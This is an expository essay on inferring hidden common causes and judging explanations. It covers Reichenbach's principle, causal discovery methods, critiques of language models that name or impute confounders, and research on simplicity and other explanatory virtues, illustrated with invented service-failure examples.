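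Before judging a posited cause, an evaluator should compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed influence. If the rates are the same, it hardly matters how plausible the mechanism is.

### Common causes and screening off

Hans Reichenbach set out the classic argument for positing a hidden cause in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, the two bulbs could have burned out together by chance, but that is so unlikely that anyone would look for a blown fuse. Hofer-Szabó quotes the general rule in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause".

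The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the rule exactly. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

According to the principle, either A then causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C satisfies four conditions:

- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
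- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)
- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

The two inequalities mean that C makes each effect more likely. The two equations mean that once you know whether C has occurred, learning whether A has occurred doesn't change the probability of B, so C is said to "screen off" A from B. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If you already know that the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely even if the barometer is broken and doesn't fall. The four conditions entail that A and B are correlated, which is why a common cause can explain the correlation.

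To see this in numbers, suppose that a hidden fault C is present in 10% of all hours. Two online services, A and B, each fail in 80% of the hours when C is present and in 5% of the others. These figures are invented. Each service then fails in 12.5% of all hours:

P(A) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

If the failures were independent, both services would be down in 0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.016, of all hours. In fact both are down four times as often:

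P(A and B) = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.066

Over 1,000 hours, engineers would see about 66 joint failures instead of 16. An engineer who hears that A is down should raise her estimate of the chance that B is down from 12.5% to 53%. But if she already knows whether C is present, hearing about A shouldn't change her estimate for B, which is 80% when C is present and 5% when it is absent.

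When both services are down, the probability that C is present is 0.064 ÷ 0.066, or about 97%. That figure depends on the invented rates. The principle alone supports only the general conclusion that these services have a common cause of failure. It does not show whether that cause was present tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Reichenbach's example of two actors who often eat together and sometimes fall ill together. With its assumed numbers, when both actors are ill on a given night, there is only an 88% probability that tainted food is the cause.

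### Correlations without a hidden common cause

*Common Cause Abduction* distinguishes two readings of the principle. The stronger reading is that every such correlation has a common cause. The weaker is that it is reasonable to believe in one, though further information may defeat that belief. The known exceptions count heavily against the stronger reading but only limit the weaker one.

Quantum physics provides an exception. When physicists prepare two particles together and measure them far apart, the results are correlated to a degree that depends on the directions of measurement. The encyclopedia article *Common Cause Principle* explains that if one common cause accounted for the correlations in all directions, they would obey Bell's inequality, which limits how strong they can be. Experiments have found correlations that exceed this limit.

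Selection effects are much more likely to mislead an AI system that diagnoses failures. Suppose that services A and B fail independently, each in 12.5% of hours, and that engineers file a report only when at least one of them is down. A is down in 53% of all reports, but in only 12.5% of the reports in which B is down. A model that reads only the reports will find that A is less likely to be down when B is down. It might posit a hidden mechanism that moves load from one service to the other, but the pattern comes entirely from the reporting rule.

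Shared time trends can also produce a correlation. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's example, bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice both rose over the centuries for separate reasons, so years with expensive bread were also years with high water. Similarly, a program's memory use and a company's customer count may both grow all year. Comparing week-to-week changes instead of levels usually shows whether any correlation remains to be explained.

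Some correlations hold because two descriptions overlap. If a dart can land anywhere on a board, landing in a small circle is correlated with landing in a larger circle around it, and no cause is needed to link the two. Monitoring systems generate many such pairs. An alert for "error rate above 5%" and one for "success rate below 95%" always go off together, so a model's explanation that treats them as two symptoms of one hidden fault counts the same fact twice.

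A real common cause may also fail to screen off its effects from each other. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it does. Given that the process has run, the two appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that screening off would require. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. But describing a cause too vaguely can have the same effect. If mild database faults seldom stop either service and severe ones usually stop both, "a database fault" will not screen off the failures, although the exact severity might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that, conversely, something can satisfy all the conditions without being a common cause.

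### One posit for one phenomenon

In a play by Molière, a medical candidate says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The joke works because the power is a hidden cause whose only effect is the one it explains.

In *Patterns of Abduction* (2008), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives a criterion for judging hidden causes. A new entity or property is worth investigating if it unifies several correlated phenomena, none of which follows from another by definition. One introduced to explain a single phenomenon is speculative and ad hoc. Schurz's example of a successful posit is the kind "metal". Certain substances shine, bend without breaking, and conduct both heat and electricity. These properties regularly occur together, though nothing in the meaning of "shiny" implies "conducts heat". People inferred that these substances share some inner character long before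 anyone knew about the electrons that account for it.

Requiring the phenomena to be independent in meaning serves the same purpose as the restriction on overlapping events in the dartboard case. Without this requirement, the sleep-inducing power could pass the test by "explaining" both that opium makes people sleep and that it stops them from staying awake.

Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna in the 1840s, inferred a hidden cause by connecting two phenomena. Childbed fever was far more common in one maternity division of his hospital than in the other. Then a scalpel punctured his colleague Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died with the same symptoms. Semmelweis posited that "cadaveric matter" had entered the blood in both cases, and that doctors and students who also handled corpses had carried it to the mothers. *Common Cause Abduction* treats the link between the two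 phenomena as a probabilistic correlation, but Kolletschka's death was a single event, so there was no frequency to compare. Semmelweis had noticed a resemblance, which can be a good reason to suspect a common cause but does not allow a calculation like the one for the two divisions.

When frequency data are available, probability theory gives a reason to prefer hidden causes that explain several phenomena. Suppose engineers have records only for service A, which fails in 12.5% of hours with no pattern over time. The hypothesis that there is a hidden fault C predicts this, but so does the hypothesis that A simply fails at that rate. Both give every possible record the same probability, so no amount of data from A alone can favour the hidden fault.

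Records for both services change this. If joint failures, single failures and hours without failure occur over 100 hours in the proportions that C would produce, the data are about 1,800 times as probable on the common cause story as on the story that the services fail independently. (The data would be equally probable if A's failures brought down B, so the engineers would still have to rule that out.)

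### Whether Bayesian confirmation rewards empty posits

Schurz has also argued that the usual Bayesian account, on which evidence confirms any hypothesis that it makes more probable, is too kind to posits like the sleep-inducing power. Suppose someone proposes that a spirit made service A fail in the past hour. This hypothesis, H, entails the failure, E, so the likelihood P(E | H) is 1 and Bayes' rule reduces to:

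P(H | E) = P(H) ÷ P(E)

A fails in 12.5% of hours, so P(E) is 0.125, and observing a failure makes the spirit hypothesis eight times as probable. The same is true of a demon, a curse, or any other hypothesis that entails the failure. Schurz calls this pseudo-confirmation.

Bayesians reply that the prior solves the problem. If the spirit had a probability of one in a billion, the evidence raises it to eight in a billion, which is still too low to act on. If a more probable rival, such as a full disk, also entails the failure, the evidence multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

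Schurz objects that nothing in Bayes' rule stops a believer in spirits from starting with a high prior. He adds that the whole increase in H's probability comes from the part of H that repeats the evidence. The failure rules out the possibility that A kept running, which raises the probability of every hypothesis that entails the failure. H's further claims, such as that spirits exist and meddle with servers, get no support of their own.

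The Bayesian reply is sound, but it helps an evaluator less than it helps the reasoner. An evaluator usually can't see what prior the model gave its explanation, or whether it used anything like a prior, but can check whether the posited cause does more than restate the fact it is meant to explain. For example, attributing repeated crashes to "latent instability in the service" only restates that the service crashes repeatedly.

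### A particle posited for missing energy

We can test Schurz's criterion on the neutrino, a posit that turned out to be right. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. By the late 1920s physicists knew that each nucleus of a given kind loses the same amount of energy, but that the electrons carry anywhere from almost none of it to nearly all of it. Some energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy for such processes. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle with no electric charge, now called the neutrino, carried off the difference. He called the idea a "desperate remedy". Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle in 1956.

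Pauli's letter proposed a new particle to solve two puzzles, though physicists usually mention only the one about energy. In their version, he introduced one new entity for one anomaly, so Schurz's criterion would have marked a real particle as speculative. The second puzzle makes the case slightly more favorable to Schurz. Some nuclei, including nitrogen, behaved as if they contained an even number of particles when the accepted count was odd, and an extra neutral particle inside the nucleus would correct the count. But Pauli was wrong to explain both puzzles with the same particle. The neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, solved the nitrogen puzzle, and the neutrino solved only the energy puzzle.

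The neutrino still differed from a sleep-inducing power because Pauli gave it definite properties, including a fixed spin and a small mass, and it followed that no electron could come out with more energy than the nucleus had lost. Leverrier also posited Neptune to explain a single anomaly, and he could say where in the sky to look for it. Schurz's criterion therefore works better as a reason to investigate a posited cause than as a reason to dismiss one. A cause that unifies several phenomena deserves a closer look, but so does a cause posited for one precisely measured anomaly if it has properties that someone could check.

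### What causal discovery algorithms can show

Causal discovery algorithms extend Reichenbach's reasoning to many variables. They find patterns of dependence and independence in data and identify which causal arrangements could have produced them. Some, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes.

The two services show how an algorithm can detect a hidden cause. Suppose a backup job runs on A's machines in a quarter of all hours, chosen at random. A fails in 20% of the hours with the job and in 10% of those without it. If A's failures were responsible for the whole correlation between the services, the job would also affect B, which would fail in about 16% of the hours with the job and 11% of the others. In fact B fails in 12.5% of both, so A's failures do not cause B's. A similar job on B's machines makes B fail more often but does not affect A, so B's failures do not cause A's either.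 Since the failures are still correlated, Reichenbach's principle leaves only a common cause, which is hidden if nothing in the records screens off the failures from each other.

This conclusion assumes that the records are not a biased selection and that influences do not cancel out exactly, which specialists call faithfulness. If A's failures raised B's failure rate by one route and lowered it equally by another, the backup job would leave that rate unchanged even though A did affect B. A small difference between the rates could also go unnoticed if the record is short.

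Even if every assumption holds, the two-headed arrow that FCI draws between a pair of variables indicates a hidden cause without identifying it. A failing network switch, an overloaded database or an unreliable power supply could each produce the same pattern, as could several of them together. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* that existing methods recover where hidden variables sit in a causal structure, but not what they are.

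Even detecting that a hidden cause exists is hard in practice. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network on artificial datasets to predict which pairs of variables share a hidden cause, and compared it with FCI and another network, CDFM. They scored each method by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged pairs that have a hidden common cause with the share of all pairs with a hidden common cause that the method flags.

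| Test | FoundCause | FCI | CDFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data like the training data | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.111 |
| Five benchmark networks with some well-connected variables hidden | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.126 |
| Fourteen benchmark datasets with a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.052 |

FoundCause did much better at recovering direct causal links between recorded variables, with an average F1 of 0.531 on the fourteen benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore treat a two-headed arrow from any of these methods as a lead to follow up, not as an established hidden cause that a language model only has to name.

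### Language models that name the hidden variable

Du and colleagues use language models to name hidden variables. Their system, TLVD, first runs a discovery algorithm on the data to place the hidden variables. Several language models then propose what each one might be, based on the recorded variables around it, and a coordinating model combines their answers. The system also retrieves texts relevant to the proposed causal links from sources such as Wikipedia and research archives.

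On three hospital datasets about cancer and pain, the accuracy of the names ranged from 0.75 to 0.83. OpenAI's deep research agent, the strongest competing method overall, scored between 0.43 and 0.55. So language models can often identify a hidden variable from its neighbouring variables.

The retrieved texts are weaker support than they appear. An article stating that stress worsens pain is evidence that stress could be the hidden variable, but it contains no information about these patients, and many other things worsen pain too. A search for texts that support a plausible name will usually find some, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that the literature does little to separate right names from wrong ones. When they replaced the proposing models with two small ones, accuracy on the pain data fell to 0.25, but the evidence's reliability score was a perfect 1.0.

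The name such a system gives to a hidden cause is a conjecture. The data support the claim that a hidden cause exists, to the extent that the algorithm is reliable, while general knowledge makes one name more plausible than another. To show that the name is right, someone would have to measure the proposed cause.

### Language models that fill in its values

A confounder is a common cause of a treatment and an outcome, and it can make a useless treatment look effective. If richer patients are more likely both to have an operation and to recover, the operation will seem to work better than it does. Statisticians can correct for income if they have recorded it. Some researchers have tried to correct for confounders without measuring them.

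*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) presents ProCI, a method that asks a language model to name a confounder missing from the data and then estimate its value for each person. For a study of a job training programme, the model DeepSeek-R1 proposed access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history. These are reasonable suggestions, since each could affect both who enrols and who finds work, and an analyst could ask the participants about all three.

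The model infers the hidden cause's values from each person's recorded characteristics, treatment and outcome. In the paper's illustration, it assigns high or low income to patients who may have had surgery. It treats timely surgery and a good recovery as signs of high income, and no treatment or a poor outcome as signs of low income. Nobody has observed these incomes, which restate the treatment and outcome they were inferred from.

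Correcting for such a variable can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have surgery, and half of each group recovers, so the surgery makes no difference. The rule labels the 25 patients who had surgery and recovered as rich and everyone else as poor. Among the "poor", none of the surgery patients recovered, while half of the others did. An analyst who compares patients of equal income will conclude that the surgery is harmful. ProCI reduces the problem by prompting the model for a range of probable values and drawing one at random, but the range still depends on the outcome.

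ProCI does test whether treatment is independent of how each person would have fared with and without treatment, once the new variable is included. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the language model also fills in the missing one. The paper defends this by arguing that the model's knowledge of the world potentially covers all the relevant confounders, which is close to what the test was supposed to establish.

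Independence is also easy to obtain. Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2026) point out in *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* that inventing a hidden variable Z and setting it equal to X makes X and Y independent given Z, even if they have no common cause. Once you know Z you know X, so Y adds no information about X. To guard against this, the paper's method penalizes complexity and prefers the causal model that gives the shortest total description of the data. ProCI needs a similar safeguard, because values that a language model derives from the treatment partly copy it.

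The paper's other evidence is mixed. ProCI's invented variables carry more information about treatment and outcome than random ones do, but this is unsurprising because the model was given both when it generated them. The paper also reports that ProCI consistently improves estimates of treatment effects on two standard datasets. Its results table has 80 comparisons, covering five estimation methods, two language models and eight measures of error, and ProCI improved the score in 59 of them and worsened it in 20. For one method, GPT-4o's variables more than doubled the error in the estimated effect of job training on new data, from 0.147 to 0.322, while DeepSeek-R1's reduced it to 0.066.

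Zhu and Liu (2025), in *VIGOR+*, observe that confounders named by language models often sound right but add almost no information. VIGOR+ generates a variable as ProCI does, measures how much it improves the fit of a statistical model, and sends the result back to the language model with advice for another attempt. They tested it on records of 10,000 pairs of twins, in which the "treatment" is being the heavier twin and the outcome is death within a year. A variable had to improve the fit by more than 0.01 and correlate strongly enough with a hidden factor that the statistical model had estimated.

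| Round | Proposed confounder | Improvement in fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placental Function Efficiency | 0.002 | Rejected |
| 2 | Genetic Susceptibility | 0.0045 | Rejected |
| 3 | Prenatal Care Quality Index | 0.0112 | Accepted |

Prenatal care, the accepted variable, cannot be a confounder in these data. Twins share their mother's care, and each pair has one heavier and one lighter twin, so good care is exactly as common among the heavier twins as among the lighter ones. Care may well affect how many babies survive, but it cannot explain why one twin was heavier than the other. It therefore fails Reichenbach's requirement that a common cause make both effects more likely. The placenta was a better candidate, since one twin can receive more nourishment than the other.

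The column that passed the test held numbers the language model had generated separately for each twin, although the quantity it was named for should have been the same for both. Zhu and Liu also report that the new variable moved the estimated effect of being heavier from −0.0092 to −0.0055, close to a reference value of about −0.005, and take this as a sign that it captured real confounding. But the plain difference in mortality between heavier and lighter twins, −0.0250, already compares babies whose mothers had the same prenatal care, so adjusting for that care should not change it.

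Under the definition given earlier, an invented income or care score is a fabrication if the analyst presents it as information about the people in the study, but it is harmless if the analyst presents it as an assumption and shows what follows from it.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives the models a more modest job. They suggest confounders that a study may have missed, but they do not fill in values for them. Instead they calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the study's result. One measure of this is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. If the outcome is RR times as likely with the supposed cause as without it, then:

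E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose an engineer suspects that A's failures bring down B. B fails in 53% of the hours when A is down and in 6.7% of the others, so the risk ratio is about 7.9 and the E-value is about 15. A hidden cause with equally strong links to both services could account for the whole correlation only if each link had a ratio of at least 15. The fault C in the example is strong enough, because B is 16 times as likely to fail when C is present, and C is 28 times as common in the hours when A is down.

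The engineer can then check a model's suggestions against the records. The model might propose heavy traffic, for example. If heavy traffic only triples B's failure rate, it cannot explain the whole correlation, no matter how often it coincides with A's failures.

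## Whether simplicity, scope and other explanatory virtues point to truth

Often more than one suggestion will fit the engineer's records. Suppose a failing network switch and a faulty shared database would each account for every joint failure of the two services. She can't tell from the records which explanation is right. Philosophers usually suggest choosing by explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, scope and fit with background knowledge. These help her find the truth only if true explanations have them more often than false ones do, and the case for that differs greatly between virtues.

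### What the virtues are

Philosophers' lists of explanatory virtues overlap, but they don't always use terms in the same way. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview* compares several later lists. In Paul Thagard's, "consilience" means bringing different areas of fact under one theory, while Stathis Psillos uses the word for agreement with background knowledge.

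"Simplicity" causes the most confusion, because there are at least three things to count:

- entities, the individual things that an explanation posits
- kinds, the types of thing to which those entities belong
- adjustable parameters, the numbers that an explanation leaves open for the data to settle

Leverrier added one entity to the solar system but no new kind of entity. Thomson's theory of cathode rays required an enormous number of particles but only one new kind. The hidden fault C that brings down two services is one entity of one kind, but it has five adjustable parameters: how often the fault is present, and how often each service fails with it and without it.

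People also tend to confuse scope with unification. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, judges scope by how wide and varied a range of facts one hypothesis makes predictions about, and unification by how few independent hypotheses it takes to cover a given range of facts. If five alerts sound in one night, a broken switch that accounts for all five is a more unified explanation than a broken switch plus two unrelated bugs. If the switch hypothesis also predicts which other machines lost their connection, it has wider scope than one that covers only the five alerts.

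A hypothesis fits background knowledge if it is probable given everything we know about the case. It is familiar if it is of a type we have often seen. Configuration changes are a familiar cause of outages, but a configuration change fits this outage badly if the change log is empty for the past week. Language models learn from their training text which causes people usually name, so they can easily produce a familiar explanation, but whether it fits may depend on a log they were not given.

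Most lists include several other virtues. An explanation is precise if it allows only a narrow range of outcomes. It supplies a mechanism if it gives the steps by which the cause produces the effect. It is fruitful if it accounts for facts that nobody knew when it was proposed. The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody could easily alter it to fit contrary data. "The service had an intermittent problem" is easy to vary because it would fit almost any log.

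### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished two senses in which an explanation can be the best: the likeliest, which is the most probable given the evidence, and the loveliest, which would give the deepest understanding if true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is almost certainly true but gives hardly any understanding. A conspiracy theory that ties together dozens of odd facts may be very lovely but almost certainly false.

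Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. If IBE were only a rule to infer the likeliest explanation, it would be useless to anyone who did not already know which explanation that was.

It is unclear why a lovelier explanation should be a likelier one. Lipton called this Voltaire's objection, after the author of *Candide*, which mocks the doctrine that ours is the best of all possible worlds. The actual world may not be the one that the loveliest explanation describes. For example, an outage may have four minor causes that happened to coincide, in which case an elegant explanation with a single cause will be wrong.

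One reply appeals to the historical record. Psillos argues that a method of inference is justified if it produces more truths than falsehoods, whether or not anyone can prove in advance that it will. William Lycan objects that nobody can check whether it does, because people use the virtues to decide which theories are true. Cabrera answers that one could instead count how many theories with successful predictions were simple or unified.

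The historical record of unifying theories is less encouraging than it once seemed. In 1840 William Whewell, who admired Newton's physics for uniting the motions of falling bodies and planets, wrote that no theory with this kind of support had ever turned out to be false. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's. Elliott Sober adds that people remember the grand theories that succeeded and forget the equally grand ones that failed. Cabrera knew of no study that had counted both the successes and the failures.

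Others, including Richard Swinburne, treat the link between simplicity and truth as a basic principle that needs no evidence. This won't persuade anyone who doubts the link. Cabrera more usefully proposes taking the virtues one at a time and asking whether each makes a hypothesis more probable.

Fit with background knowledge is easy to connect to truth, because saying that a hypothesis fits what one knows more or less means that it was probable before the new evidence arrived. But fit is only as reliable a guide as the background knowledge itself. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in particles, and for about twenty years most physicists rejected the idea because it conflicted with the wave theory they accepted.

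### Whether informative theories are less probable

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of IBE, argued in 1983 that some virtues can't be evidence of truth at all. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, set out his argument in steps:

1. If one theory contains all the information in another and adds more, it cannot be more probable than the other.
2. A feature of a theory gives a reason to believe it only if it makes the theory more probable.
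3. So features that make a theory more informative give no reason to believe it.
4. Better explanations are often more informative, so the fact that one theory explains better than another is no reason to believe it instead.

By the rules of probability, adding details to an explanation cannot make it more probable. In the invented example from the first section, the probability that a load balancer change caused the failed attachments was 40%. Suppose a model adds which setting changed, who changed it and why that blocked large files. If each detail is 80% probable given everything before it, the full story has a probability of 0.40 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%, even though most readers would find it the better explanation.

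McCain and Poston first reply that this step rarely applies to the theories scientists choose between. Kepler found that planets move faster when they are nearer the sun, and Newton's theory explained why. Physicists replaced Kepler's law with something more general rather than adding Newton's theory to it as an extra clause, and the step does not cover replacements.

They also object that this reasoning would count against every uncertain belief, however one arrived at it, because adding an uncertain belief to a set of beliefs lowers the probability that the whole set is true. By that standard, you should not believe that a card drawn at random will not be the king of hearts, although the probability is 98%.

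If beliefs come in degrees, the difficulty mostly disappears. McCain and Poston take two facts, p and q, and two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The first has a prior of 0.3 and gives each fact a probability of 0.9. The second has a prior of 0.7 and gives each fact a probability of 0.3. Given either hypothesis, the two facts are independent. Bayes' rule then yields:

P(first | p and q) = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

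The probability of the hypothesis that better accounts for the facts has risen from 30% to 79%. The relevant comparison is between the two hypotheses, not between "p, q and the first hypothesis" and the more probable "p and q".

Their remaining reply is weaker. They distinguish the balance of evidence, which is how probable it makes a claim, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. They argue that statistics had already made it practically certain that smoking causes cancer, so discovering the mechanism may have added weight without changing the probability. If part of the statistical data later turned out to be fraudulent, the mechanism would keep the claim secure. They are right, but that security comes from the evidence for the mechanism. An invented mechanism would be just as informative but would provide no security.

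Van Fraassen's argument therefore fails as a general case against explanatory reasoning, but its first step is useful for reading AI output. Each detail a model adds to an explanation is another claim that needs support. Evidence for "something in the load balancer" does not carry over to a longer explanation that also specifies a setting, a time and a mechanism.

### Whether the virtues measure explanatory power

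Elliott uses pairs of hypotheses that differ in a single virtue to argue that the virtues don't show which hypothesis would best explain the evidence if true. Harman's rule favours the best explanation in this sense, and he suggested finding it by asking which hypothesis is simplest, most plausible, widest in scope and least ad hoc. Philosophers have generally assumed that this method works.

The first pair concerns why people can see stars millions of light years away. Most astronomers would answer that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and the speed of light in a vacuum is constant, so the light has had time to arrive. The creationist Barry Setterfield answers that the universe is less than 10,000 years old but light used to travel much faster. His hypothesis is wildly implausible, but if it were true, it would give you as good an understanding of why the light has reached Earth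 as you have now.

The second pair concerns Uri Geller, who claimed psychic powers but failed to show any on *The Tonight Show* in 1973, after the magician James Randi had advised the host on how to prevent trickery. Geller said he was having an off night. This is a textbook ad hoc excuse, but it would fully explain his failure if it were true and he did have powers.

Elliott illustrates simplicity with a friend who arrives without the drinks she promised to buy. Either the shop had run out, or it had run out and she had also forgotten her wallet. Elliott's example of unification is a dog park where all the boxers have short tails. Either all short-tailed boxers have had their tails cropped, or some have and others were born that way. In both cases, the less simple or less unified hypothesis would, if true, explain the fact as well as its rival. Elliott concludes that the virtues are a guide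 to which hypothesis to believe, but not because they measure how much it would explain.

She argues persuasively that the virtues don't measure how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand, since that no longer matters once you suppose the hypothesis is true. Her cases are less convincing as evidence that each virtue separately tracks truth. In the drinks example, she stipulates that the two hypotheses are equally plausible beforehand, and each guarantees that the friend arrives with nothing, so Bayes' rule leaves them equally probable. People presumably prefer the simpler story because friends usually remember their wallets, but the stipulation excludes that information. The Geller example has the same problem, because an off night on the one evening when Randi had seen to the props was improbable from the start.

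If Elliott is right, the satisfaction of finally understanding something is poor evidence that the explanation is correct. A false explanation can produce the same satisfaction, because a reader who follows it is already supposing that it is true.

### Where simplicity has a proved link to accuracy

The easiest defence of simplicity uses the rule behind van Fraassen's first step. "The load balancer failed" is at least as probable as "the load balancer failed and so did the database", because the second claim includes the first. Sober calls this the razor of silence, which favours an explanation that doesn't mention the database. His razor of denial instead favours "the load balancer failed and the database did not" over "both failed". No rule of probability supports that preference, and if the two components share a power supply, "both failed" may well be more probable.

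There is a stronger result for adjustable parameters. Any set of measurements contains noise, meaning accidental variation that will not recur. A straight line can follow only the broad trend in a scatter of points, but a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point. Because such a curve fits the noise too, it predicts new points badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

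In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why simplicity matters here. The theorem gives an estimate of how accurately a model will predict new data:

estimated predictive accuracy = (log L − k) ÷ N

Here L is the probability that the model assigns to the existing data at its best-fitting parameter values, log is the natural logarithm, k is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of observations. Each parameter carries a penalty of one unit, so an extra parameter is justified only if it raises log L by more than one.

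In the example of the two failing services, the records from 100 hours were about 1,800 times as probable under the hidden fault explanation as under the explanation that the services fail independently. The natural logarithm of 1,800 is about 7.5, so the hidden fault explanation gains 7.5 units of fit. It has five parameters, while the independent explanation has two, one failure rate for each service. The penalty for the three extra parameters is 3 units, so the hidden fault explanation still scores higher. With only 30 hours of records in the same proportions, it would gain about 2.2 units, which is less than the penalty. An engineer with so little data would make better predictions, on average, by ignoring the hidden fault, even though it is real.

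Simplicity in this sense has a proven link to accuracy if the new data come from the same process as the old and there are enough data for the parameter estimates to behave regularly. Even then, the estimate of accuracy is correct only on average, so it can be wrong in a particular case.

Accuracy also doesn't guarantee truth. A third story, in which A's failures bring down B, has three parameters: how often A fails, and how often B fails when A is up and when A is down. It fits the records exactly as well as the hidden-fault story with fewer parameters, so it scores higher, although it is false. (The two stories tie if each is counted as having three parameters, on the grounds that records of two services can fix only three numbers.) Both stories would predict next month's records equally well, but they give different predictions for what would happen if engineers deliberately switched A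 off. The false story implies that B would then fail 53% of the time, when B would actually continue to fail in 12.5% of hours.

No comparable theorem exists for the number of entities or kinds. The formula contains no term for either, and an explanation that names one cause may have more adjustable parameters than one that names three. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* observes that proposals about the benefits of simplicity often rest on particular formal systems. Someone who praises a verbal explanation for its simplicity can't apply the result without showing which parameters the explanation has and how well it fits.

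### How people overrate simple explanations

People prefer simple explanations more strongly than any of these arguments would justify. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured this preference with invented diseases, so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of real ones. Participants read about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two others always cause one symptom each. When Lombrozo didn't say how common the diseases were, 96% of participants chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That may be reasonable, since catching one disease is more probable than catching two if all three are equally common.

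In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. For one group, the single disease affected 50 aliens and the other two affected 610 and 620. If aliens catch the diseases independently, the probability of having the single disease is 50 ÷ 750, or about 7%, and the probability of having both of the others is (610 ÷ 750) × (620 ÷ 750), or about 67%. The pair is about ten times as probable, but more than a third of the group chose the single disease.

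Across eight such groups, 71% chose the simpler explanation. Students responded to the numbers about as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, but as though they had started out thinking the simpler explanation four times as probable as the alternative. Nothing in the problem justified this initial preference, because the disease frequencies already gave the priors. Poor arithmetic had little to do with it. Most of the students could multiply two probabilities when asked to, and those who could were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

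About half the students said they had chosen the more probable explanation, including some who had not, so simplicity apparently affected what seemed probable to them. Simplicity could also distort memory. In a third experiment, people who settled on a simple but improbable explanation later overestimated how common its cause had been. In the fourth, people no longer preferred the simple explanation once the probabilities clearly and explicitly favoured the complex one.

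Later studies found limits to the effect. In an experiment with 544 adults, reported in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, the preference was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes for two separate effects, as in Lombrozo's task. It was modest when there was only one effect to explain, and a different causal structure reversed it. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations usually have higher priors but often account for the data less well, so neither a preference for simplicity nor one for complexity is always a mistake.

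An incident reviewer faces much the same choice as the students in Lombrozo's experiments. The reviewer will probably find a report that blames one component more convincing than a report that blames two, even with the failure rates at hand. Multiplying the rates explicitly, as in the fourth experiment, is an easy precaution.

### Scoring AI explanations by their virtues

If people judge the virtues unreliably, a program might do better. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues built one called IBE-Eval, described in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024). They took questions from two collections, COPA and E-CARE. Each question describes an everyday event and offers two possible causes or effects. A language model wrote an explanation for each answer, as a series of if-then statements with the assumptions behind them. IBE-Eval scored both explanations and chose the answer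 whose explanation scored higher.

The score combines four features, one of which has two measures. The last column shows how often each measure picked the right answer when used alone. The ranges cover both collections and the three models that wrote the explanations, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2.

| Feature | How IBE-Eval computes it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into a logic program, and a solver tries to derive the conclusion from the premise | 51–55% |
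| Parsimony, as proof depth | The number of rules in that derivation; fewer is better | 53–67% |
| Parsimony, as concept drift | The number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the question nor the answer; fewer is better | 57–67% |
| Coherence | A trained model scores how strongly each "if" part supports its "then" part, and the program averages the scores | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty | Another trained model scores the hedging, such as "might" or "probably"; less is better | 56–70% |
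| All together | A linear model fitted to a small set of examples | 70–77% |

When asked to judge which explanation was better, GPT-3.5 scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored between 90% and 100%, but they were the researchers themselves. All three models are several generations old, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, though the method and its failures still matter.

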